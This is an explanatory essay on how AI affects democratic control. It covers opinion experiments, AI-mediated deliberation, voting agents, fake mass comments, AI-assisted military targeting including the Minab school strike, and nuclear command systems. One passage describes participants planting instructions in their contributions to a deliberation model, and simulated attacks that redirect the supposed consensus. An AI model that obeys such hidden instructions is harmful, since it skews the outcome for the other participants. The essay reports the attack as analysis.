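Mistrust of a particular politician might make citizens more willing to hand decisions to AI. *Ad Machina* describes an experiment from the summer of 2024, in which about 2,500 Americans said whether they would let AI set the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. President Trump, a Republican, had first appointed Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Fed, and President Biden, a Democrat, had kept him on, so the researchers could truthfully describe him as either party's choice. Respondents who learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell were more willing to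 let AI make the decision. Among people whose view of Powell changed because of this information, support rose by over 45 percent. If that is a relative increase, it would raise support from 20 to 29 percent, for example.

People who want AI in charge while the other side holds office would presumably want a human back once their own side won, so they are not really asking for AI to govern. Interest rates are also a favourable case for AI, because unelected experts already set them.

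### What changes people's answers

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave 1,201 people in Britain short descriptions of how the state might handle taxes, welfare claims and bail. In some, officials did the work, and in others, AI did the routine parts with clear benefits. Reading about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. But it also raised agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" by about a third of a point, from 4.14.

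Other participants read about the same benefits plus a warning that the state might become unable to manage without AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Each warning raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4 and lowered trust below the level among those who read about human officials. Of those warned that the state might become dependent on AI, 82 percent felt a loss of control, compared with 45 percent of those who read about officials.

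Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". A government wins support with faster services, uses more AI, and loses that support when people notice that they can't easily go back. This is plausible, but the experiment's design favours it, because no group read a matching warning about human officials. Officials can also be hard to challenge or understand, as Dutch parents wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud found. The results also show that these opinions are unsettled, since adding one paragraph of warning raised the sense of lost control by almost a point.

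People can view AI more favorably when asked about a concrete case than when asked a general question. In the summer of 2022, when Germany was worried about Russian gas, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans to each judge one of two ways of choosing sites for wind turbines. Either a council of citizens proposed the sites, or an AI system proposed them using data that included how far local people accepted wind power. The regional authority had the final say in both cases.

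People thought the AI arrangement gave citizens slightly less of a say than a citizens' council did, by 0.23 on a five-point scale. They found the two about equally fair, acceptable and likely to achieve their goals. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference in fairness of much more than a tenth of a point. This is a surprisingly good result for AI, because the comparison was with a citizens' council, which German planners don't routinely use. Telling people that energy was a matter of national security made no measurable difference. Yet in a general survey that Lünich and colleagues cite, only about 15 percent of Germans said they favoured AI in political decisions.

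### Why hypothetical answers are weak evidence

Most of these respondents had never experienced what they were judging. One person who supports AI that helps members of parliament may be picturing a better search engine, and another a chatbot that drafts laws. The questions usually leave out the most important details, such as who sets the AI's goals and whether voters can reverse a decision. Respondents also face no consequences for their answers.

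A field experiment that began in February 2023 suggests that experience with an algorithm may not settle people's views about it. Researchers hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and about 1,500 of them completed the study. Each worker learned that either an algorithm or a member of staff had assigned them to a task. Some got the well-paid task they wanted and some didn't, though the work was secretly the same. Workers who complained about the algorithm said it didn't know them, and those who complained about a member of staff named Danielle said the same about her.

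Several days later, an apparently unrelated employer asked the workers whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as parole and food aid. Having had an algorithm as a boss did not change their answers, whether it had treated them well or badly. Reading experts' comments about AI as part of the job did shift their views slightly. Losing two dollars is minor compared with losing rent money, so a worse experience might have had more effect. But the workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort, which a poll of their political opinions would not have shown.

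Polls also don't capture how governments introduce AI. Governments automate one office at a time, seldom offering the public a choice between politicians and machines, and people either object or put up with it. A tool now sets care funding for some older Australians, who never chose it, and those who haven't complained may not have consented.

### Machines that run the discussion

AI might also help citizens do their part in politics. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine helps divided groups find common ground. Each member writes down an opinion. A language model drafts several group statements, another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects the draft with the best predicted rankings across the group. Members then criticise that draft, and the system revises it. In experiments its developers published in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of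 human mediators 56 percent of the time.

People who have only heard about such tools are less keen. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch told 1,850 Germans about public discussions in which either a human or an AI would do jobs such as summarising the arguments (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). Interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower on a seven-point scale when AI did the job, and expectations of the discussion's quality fell by about as much. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. People particularly disliked having AI summarise and organise arguments, which researchers consider its most promising use. They minded AI fact-checking much less, though AI was arguably weaker at it.

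The two findings are compatible. People may like the tool once they have used it, but they decide whether to come before they have tried it. The penalty occurred mostly among people who saw little benefit or much danger in AI, and it almost disappeared among enthusiasts. Suppose a town invites 1,000 residents, half of them sceptical of AI, to an AI-run discussion. If 6 percent of the sceptics and 10 percent of the others come, 30 sceptics and 50 others will attend. Sceptics would be half of those invited but fewer than four in ten of those present, which would be a particular problem if the discussion were about AI.

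A tool like this adds to people's influence when it lets thousands of them respond to one another, which no human mediator could manage. It starts to replace their judgement when members approve a draft because it sounds reasonable, without having argued about it, or when officials treat the draft as the group's decision. Participants can also manipulate the model by writing contributions that work as instructions to it, for example to play up one side. A human mediator can be biased too, but is unlikely to follow instructions hidden in a comment. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated such attacks and found that they can redirect the supposed consensus, though getting models to reason makes them more resistant.

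### Helping the losers accept the result

Democracies need people who don't get their way to accept the decision anyway, which political scientists call losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help produce this consent. They had 181 Americans vote on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage, and every participant lost every vote.

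Some participants first gave an AI a 45-minute spoken interview. Some saw a display that arranged people by their predicted support for the proposal, and could click on a person to hear recordings about that person's life. The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the middle of the group to around the top quarter. It did not change participants' minds about the policies. It did make them more willing to abide by the result, but that effect was smaller and less certain.

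The interview made people feel more heard, but on its own it did little to raise their trust. It also reduced the display's gain in trust from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had been interviewed felt more invested and took defeat harder. Citizens will probably mind being ignored more if their government has asked for their stories.

Each group had only about 45 people, and none of the decisions was real. More troubling, the researchers fixed every result in advance and chose which people to display so that the crowd seemed to disagree with the participant. The recordings were real, and one participant who suspected that the vote percentages were invented was reassured by hearing their own. The same display could therefore reconcile people to a rigged defeat as well as a fair one. It helps citizens understand each other, but their influence depends on whether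 they can check the count.

### An agent that votes for you

In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a software agent that could vote on individual policies, an idea known as augmented democracy. Few voters have time to study hundreds of proposals, so they now have to choose between whole party programmes. An agent could study the proposals for them.

Gudiño-Rosero tested whether language models could predict people's political choices well enough to act for them. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had compared pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. Most of the models were right 69 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50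 percent for guessing. They were usually more accurate than assuming that everyone backs their own side's programme.

Newer models would probably do better. But these predictions were based on what people with similar backgrounds had chosen, so the agent voted like a typical person from the user's background, which is almost the opposite of giving the user an individual voice. The models also predicted left-wing voters better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without degrees.

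AI agents that vote for citizens can reverse a result if they make more mistakes for one group than another. For example, 520 of 1,000 voters might have no degree and support a policy, while the other 480 are graduates who oppose it. If agents vote correctly for 70 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second, the policy gets 460 votes (520 × 0.7 + 480 × 0.2) and loses, even though 52 percent of voters support it.

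The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. A sample of 5 percent of the volunteers accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in the proposals' popularity, and adding a model's predictions raised that to about 75 percent. A parliament could use such estimates as a cheap opinion poll, but its members would still have to decide.

An AI agent adds to a citizen's influence if it finds, say, the three proposals out of 200 that affect them, explains the arguments and waits for an answer. If it casts the votes itself, it has taken over the citizen's judgement, even if they can switch it off. It also votes on what the citizen probably thinks already, so it would miss the changes of mind that come from arguing with other people. Requiring agents to ask before voting would avoid most of these problems, but people with hundreds of requests might approve them all, as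 busy caseworkers do.

### Letters that nobody wrote

Citizens also influence governments by writing to them. Writing a letter used to take some effort, so 200 letters about a bus route suggested that many people cared about it. Machine-written letters threaten this influence because one person can now send 200 different ones in a few minutes.

People faked public comments in bulk before language models existed. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to an American regulator about its internet rules in 2017 were fake, including 7.7 million from a single college student. Those campaigns used crude software and invented names, and repeated phrases could give them away, but language models can vary every message. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators,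 some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. The legislators answered GPT-3's emails almost as often as the students'.

Pickering and colleagues warn that fake messages could swamp members of parliament and make them doubt the real ones. Officials will probably respond by having AI sort the mail, as Britain has begun to do with consultations. AI would then be reading messages written by AI, and real letters would lose most of their influence even if nobody intended that.

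But AI can also help someone who writes badly, or in a second language, to make a complaint that an official will take seriously. That adds to the person's influence, because the complaint is still theirs. The official cares whether a real constituent stands behind the letter, not who chose the words. Checking that each sender exists, and counting each one once, would protect such letters better than detecting AI prose. It would also make anonymous complaints harder, which is a drawback for people who fear their government.

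### Easier referendums, worse decisions

In some countries, citizens can force a national vote by collecting enough signatures. The political scientist Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, has argued that such votes release anger that might otherwise turn into unrest, but now warns that AI will make them easier to start and worse at settling anything. A language model can draft a law without a team of lawyers, campaign software can find the people most likely to sign, and fake accounts can make a small group look like a movement. Each voter may then see a different argument written just for them, so the country never has a common debate. Unions and charities persuade people through meetings, which are too slow to keep up.

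The mechanism is convincing, but there is little evidence that AI has already done this. Altman's main illustration is a fictional campaign set in 2029. Altman also says a fake recording may have swayed a "razor-thin" Slovak election in 2023, but the winning party finished about five points ahead. Governments, not citizens, initiated two of the real votes Altman criticises, and neither government needed AI to do so. Hungary organised a consultation on Ukraine's entry to the European Union within weeks in 2025, and Qatar won 90.6 percent approval in 2024 for ending elections to its legislative council.

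Signatures also remain a barrier, since software can write a Swiss initiative but cannot supply the 100,000 voters who must sign it. If AI routinely helped campaigners collect enough signatures, there could be too many votes. Swiss voters now decide roughly ten national questions a year. If there were 100, and each took two hours to understand, a conscientious voter would need nearly four hours a week. Most people would stop voting or let an AI agent do it, even though the system is meant to give citizens more power.

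Altman wants labels on AI-made political content, heavy penalties for fake mass campaigns, and a compulsory delay between when an initiative qualifies for the ballot and when people vote on it. Altman admits that newer models can already remove the hidden marks that labels rely on. The delay looks like the best of the three, because it works even when nobody can tell which messages are fake. It would do little harm if the warning proved exaggerated, and it would give unions, charities and newspapers time to answer a campaign launched in an afternoon.

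## Can elected governments keep control of war when AI speeds it up?

A compulsory delay before a referendum is fair because both campaigns have to wait. In a war, no law makes the enemy wait, so the side that waits may lose. This is the hardest to dismiss of the arguments that people are too slow to stay in charge.

### The speed argument

The French theorist Paul Virilio argued in *Speed and Politics* (1977) that each faster weapon leaves governments less time for debate and diplomacy. He expected politics to give way to a permanent state of emergency, and in the end to machines that answered an attack by themselves. Virilio had missiles in mind, but strategists now apply similar reasoning to ordinary fighting. John Boyd, an American air force colonel, taught that the side that can observe, orient, decide and act faster wins. In 2016, after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol,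 an article in a Chinese military journal predicted a "battlefield singularity", when fighting would become too quick for the human brain and commanders would have to leave most decisions to machines. The Pentagon wants "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" and plans to redesign its work around AI, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

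Competition could turn a person's approval into a formality even if nobody intends it. Suppose staff take 180 minutes to prepare a target and a commander takes 20 minutes to approve it, a tenth of the total time. If software cuts the preparation to five minutes, approval takes 20 minutes out of 25, or 80 percent, and shortening it becomes the obvious way to save time. If the enemy has bought similar software, staff on both sides will press for shorter reviews, then for approving targets in batches, and then for approving the software's rules in advance, until a person still signs but no longer decides what to attack.

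The argument for automating decisions in war is strong when an enemy attack leaves little time to respond. A warship under missile attack has seconds, and navies already let some guns fire automatically. The argument is much weaker when the target is a bridge or a barracks, because there is time for a person to decide. Fear can also push governments to automate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI that escalates at machine speed if they are confident that they could strike back after an attack. If so, governments can ease the pressure to automate by making their forces harder to destroy.

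### From a satellite image to a missile

Armed forces call the process that leads to a strike the kill chain. In simplified form it has five steps, and a person can change the outcome at each of them:

1. Detect. Satellites, drones and intercepted messages show that something is at a certain place. People choose where to look.
2. Identify. Analysts decide what the thing is. Anyone with a newer photograph can correct the record.
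3. Propose. Planners match targets to the aims of the operation and choose weapons. They can leave a target off the list, or pick a smaller weapon or a safer hour.
4. Approve. A commander, usually with a lawyer's advice, weighs the military gain against the likely harm to civilians, and can refuse or ask for another look.
5. Strike. A crew launches the weapon. A pilot who sees something unexpected may turn back, but sailors who fire a cruise missile from hundreds of miles away see nothing of the target.

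Most of the knowledge is added at the second step, and everyone after that relies on it. A commander who reads "naval headquarters" on a screen and asks whether a naval headquarters is a lawful target will correctly conclude that it is.

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets staff move a target through these steps in one program. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that even before 2026, a unit of 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This saves a lot of labor but leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

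### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. In earlier wars, staff had needed hours to prepare target lists, and Maven condensed much of that work into minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

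Two Tomahawk missiles destroyed one of that day's targets, an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, an error that was years old when the war began. Satellite images show that the school had its own walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but entered them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

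Accounts of AI's role differ. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has insisted that people kept final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes a human made the final decision.

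These accounts could all be true. An officer can make the final decision and make it badly because he assumes the software would have raised an alarm. Specialists call this an error of omission, a form of automation bias in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

Armed forces made such mistakes long before AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used old maps and out-of-date databases to find a Yugoslav arms agency. But more targets mean more errors. If one record in 200 is wrong, a list of 100 targets has a 61 percent chance of containing no mistakes, while a list of 1,000 will contain about five. Software can also help find errors. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work says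 it has already caught some.

The Minab strike doesn't fit the speed argument well, because Iran did not set the deadline. The Trump administration ordered an overwhelming assault, and planners hoped to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. That was a military reason to hit many targets at once, but staff could have checked a fixed building months earlier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, though it's unclear whether a review would have caught the error. An elected government made each of these choices and could have chosen differently.

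Reported death tolls for the Minab school strike vary. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 deaths in March. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission gave 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and the Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. The two later figures are consistent. The March figure may be higher because early counts after a bombing often include people who were counted twice or are later found alive, but this is a guess. The safest statement is that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

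The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, though its report isn't binding. The Pentagon's own report was still unpublished in late October. Until it appears, the public won't know who approved the target, what Maven showed that person, or whether anyone raised doubts. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Amodei said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

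### Would a trained officer notice?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look before answering. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. With AI advice, people who knew least about AI switched an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with middling knowledge and 16 percent for those who knew most. A little knowledge seems to make people most willing to defer. These figures measure deference more than error, because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

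Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In rounds where the AI was wrong and participants could see enough to know it, the cadets took the wrong advice an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the public. They also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure looks too high because it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. It is based on 516 cadet trials, close to the total number of easy rounds in which cadets got any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 is about 524).

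Deadly mistakes in war can come from people overriding a correct automated system or from failures in the system itself. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after overriding a combat system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian. In 2003, failures in the automated identification system of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

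The cadets' encouraging result suggests that training helps. But they faced no real consequences, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is probably not representative of the military today. The larger problem is that every participant could look at the aircraft, whereas someone approving targets from a list may see little more than a label. The experiment also tested only whether people accept bad advice, not whether they are reassured when a machine raises no warning, as apparently happened at Central Command. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate, so if Maven improves, its users could be even more reassured by the lack of a warning.

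### What counts as human control

Campaigners and diplomats have argued for more than a decade that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Under most versions, a person must understand the target and the weapon, have time to refuse, and answer for the result. Whoever approved the Minab strike could have refused it, but apparently didn't know that the target was a school. Critics find the phrase too vague to enforce and would replace it with specific limits, such as on how long and over what area a weapon may operate unsupervised. These limits could be looser for a ship's defences than for weapons that target people in a city.

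The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so it allows weapons that choose their own targets, though senior officials must usually review those weapons first. The directive covers weapons, and Maven is planning software, so most of what went wrong at Minab falls outside it.

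At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The share of recommendations that people reject and the time they spend on each one would be better evidence. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. An audit can't undo deaths, but a commander who expects one has a reason to slow down.

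### Who sets the limits?

In the months before the war, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over this question. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon forbade mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare" (weapons that kill without human control). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped its other restrictions but kept these two.

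The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth answered that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the war began the next day. In March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose the armed forces to spying or sabotage.

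Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing.

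Neither ruling settles what the armed forces may do with AI. A company is poorly placed to settle it, because voters can't remove its directors. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Anthropic's limits were also weak in practice. They existed only in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. One supplier's refusal also changes little when the Pentagon can turn to others. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

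The president, unlike a company, answers to voters. Trump's position was that the decision belonged to the commander-in-chief, and many people who dislike how he treated Anthropic would agree with that principle. But allowing "all lawful uses" restricts the government only as much as the law does. Where Congress has passed no law, the executive sets its own limits, and a defense secretary can rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons without asking Congress.

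The legislature has the best claim to control how AI is used in war, but it has done the least. The campaign group EFF complains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress has left Americans' protection from surveillance to closed-door contract talks. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). In July Senate Democrats blocked the bill in protest against the war, which also held up Kelly's provision.

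Passing a law may not be enough either. Federal law already requires the Pentagon to run a centre for protecting civilians, but in May its inspector general found that the wider programme had lost staff, a steering committee had stopped meeting, and money for a data system had ended. Congress has stronger tools, such as withholding money. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November. Those majorities are large enough to hold hearings and withhold money, but not to override a veto.

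### Does a war without soldiers escape the voters?

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one. If machines do the fighting, that hesitation might disappear, and elected leaders could go to war without much thought for the public.

Some evidence suggests that the public is more willing to support a war when fewer of its own people are at risk. The political scientist John Mueller found in 1973 that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. If the pattern held elsewhere, a war with 10 casualties would have about 30 points more support than one with 1,000. In experiments published in 2011, Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found that Americans were less willing to back a war if it meant a draft. Low risk to soldiers can also weaken the legislature's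 control over war. American law requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya past that limit, arguing that the operation didn't count as hostilities, partly because it involved no ground troops and little danger to Americans.

However, other evidence suggests that casualties are an unreliable check on war, and not the only one. The draft did not keep the United States out of Vietnam, where more than 58,000 Americans died. Studies of the Iraq war found that people tolerate many deaths if they expect to win. Voters also care about money, fuel prices and, sometimes, foreign children. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, in War on the Rocks, reports that the war on Iran relied heavily on air strikes but still led senators to block the defence bill, although they failed to pass a resolution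 challenging the president's war powers.

So remote war probably reduces the political risk of starting a war without eliminating it. Nobody has yet fought a war almost entirely with machines, and a country that did might face less opposition at home than any of these cases suggest. To keep politicians careful without relying on soldiers' deaths, Congress could rewrite the 60-day rule so that it counts strikes as well as the danger to American troops. Then 1,000 strikes in a day would start the 60-day count even if every missile came from an unmanned ship.

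## Could a nuclear launch be left to a machine?

A 60-day limit on undeclared wars would not restrain a nuclear war, which could be over within an hour. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and equipment that warn of an attack and authorise, send or block a launch order. The speed argument is strongest here because missiles arrive in minutes. Mistakes here also do the most harm, and nobody can reverse them.

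### From warning to launch

In the United States, the response to an apparent missile attack would go roughly like this:

1. Warn. Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines within about a minute of a launch, and ground radars look for the missiles several minutes later.
2. Assess. Officers in Colorado judge how confident they are that the attack is real.
3. Advise. Commanders brief the president by phone, while a military aide opens a briefcase that holds the prepared strike options.
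4. Decide. The president picks an option, or none, and reads out a code to prove who is speaking.
5. Send. A command centre transmits a short coded order to the crews.
6. Launch. The crews check the code, and pairs of officers turn their keys together. Land-based missiles leave within a few minutes, and nobody can call them back.

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin (2019) estimate that a missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive from a distant land base and 15 from a submarine. They estimate that the president would have at most six minutes to decide, since warning, assessment and sending the order also take time.

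The six-minute limit comes partly from a choice about strategy. A president who wants to fire the land-based missiles before enemy warheads destroy them has to act on the warning alone. If the president is willing to lose those missiles, there is time to find out what happened and retaliate with submarines, which the enemy is very unlikely to find.

Many people handle the warning and the order, but only the president decides. The defence secretary has no veto, and Congress has no formal role. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* traces this arrangement to 1945, when the decision fell to Harry Truman by default because he was commander-in-chief. In 2019 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced a bill to stop a president from launching first unless Congress had declared war, but it did not pass.

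Officers must refuse an illegal order, but a missile crew can check only whether the launch code is valid. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

### Control that citizens had already lost

Dahl complained that the public had handed nuclear decisions to a small group, and he devoted a short book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), to the problem. He saw nuclear strategy as one of the best cases for guardianship, or rule by a qualified minority, because the subject is complicated and secret and there could be no chance to correct a wrong decision.

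Dahl replied that the hardest questions in nuclear strategy are moral, such as whether to threaten cities or how many deaths to risk for an ally, and physicists and generals have no special skill at answering them. Their technical expertise is also more limited than it looks, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war that could test their theories. He hoped that randomly chosen groups of citizens might study such questions and advise the government.

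A citizens' group could not meet in six minutes, but it could help decide years earlier whether the country should ever launch on a warning alone. That decision largely determines how much time the president has.

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry made a more radical case in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argued that a state that lets one person kill millions of people is a monarchy in that respect, whatever its constitution says. In 1974 Richard Nixon reportedly told members of Congress that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead 25 minutes later. Unlike a conventional war, a nuclear war doesn't need the cooperation of a legislature that declares it or of soldiers who could refuse to fight. Scarry therefore concluded that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the American constitution and that the country has to get rid of them.

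Part of her argument relies on an unusual reading of the right to bear arms, as a way of spreading the power to make war across the population. She may also blame nuclear weapons for too much, since Congress last declared war in 1942 and presidents fought many conventional wars after that without a declaration. Voters also keep some control over the weapons, because Congress funds them and could stop.

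Still, Scarry and Dahl are right that voters have never controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could take that decision away from the one person they elect to make it, and from the officers who might object. Winner thought any state with the bomb had to have a strict chain of command, but he had in mind a chain made up entirely of people.

### The Soviet dead hand

Soviet leaders feared that American missiles fired from submarines or West Germany would kill them before they could order a launch. Their engineers built a system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985, so that the order could go out anyway. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

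Soviet leaders had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It then used light, ground-motion and radiation sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If it found explosions and no working links, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. If those officers went ahead, rockets would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

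Perimeter searched for evidence of an attack and sent launch orders automatically. People still decided whether to switch it on and, in Hoffman's account, made the final decision to fire. Soviet planners had considered a version without the officers and rejected it. But the officers would have known very little and, like a caseworker who sees only a risk score, could hardly have checked the instrument readings.

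Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, thought it made war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that the country would still retaliate if the warning proved true. This is a good argument, and it explains why the Soviet Union would want a system it kept secret. Perimeter could calm the leaders in Moscow even though its secrecy prevented it from deterring the Americans. According to Lowther and McGiffin, Viktor Yesin, a general who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that Perimeter still works and has been improved.

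### Five missiles that weren't there

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the alert on as a real attack, but he reported it as a false alarm, as Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with five missiles when they had more than a thousand. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket engines.

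Nobody knows whether Petrov prevented a mistaken nuclear strike, though Arab News writes that he did. He could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors would have seen that the ground radars detected no missiles. But they might not have waited for the radars. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and the leadership half expected a surprise attack. Petrov later said that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it".

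A simple machine might have started the war. A modern AI model could easily make Petrov's argument about the number of missiles, and might make it faster. But if a government turned his reasoning into a rule and ignored any attack of fewer than 50 missiles, an enemy who learned the rule could send 40 at the capital. Petrov also distrusted the satellites because they were new. A machine judging an attack from satellite data would need some reason to doubt the data, and its designers would have to think of that reason in advance.

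Warning systems have produced several false alarms. In November 1979 a training exercise got into the live American warning computers and appeared as a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false missile warning. In January 1995 Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and officers activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Each time, people compared the alarm with other evidence and did not launch.

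### When the alarm is usually wrong

Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a detector catches 99.9 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on only one day in 100,000. In ten million days there would be about ten attacks, and the detector would almost certainly catch them all. It would also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real.

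Most people guess much higher, because they hear "99.9 percent" and forget how rare attacks are. One false alarm in 100,000 days is also one in 274 years, which is far better than the American and Soviet systems managed. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Situation | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Quiet times, one false alarm in 100,000 days | 9% |
| Quiet times, one false alarm in 20 years | 0.7% |
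| A crisis in which the daily chance of attack is one in 1,000, with one false alarm in 100,000 days | 99% |
| Quiet times, but two independent detectors must agree, each with one false alarm in 100,000 days | 99.99% |

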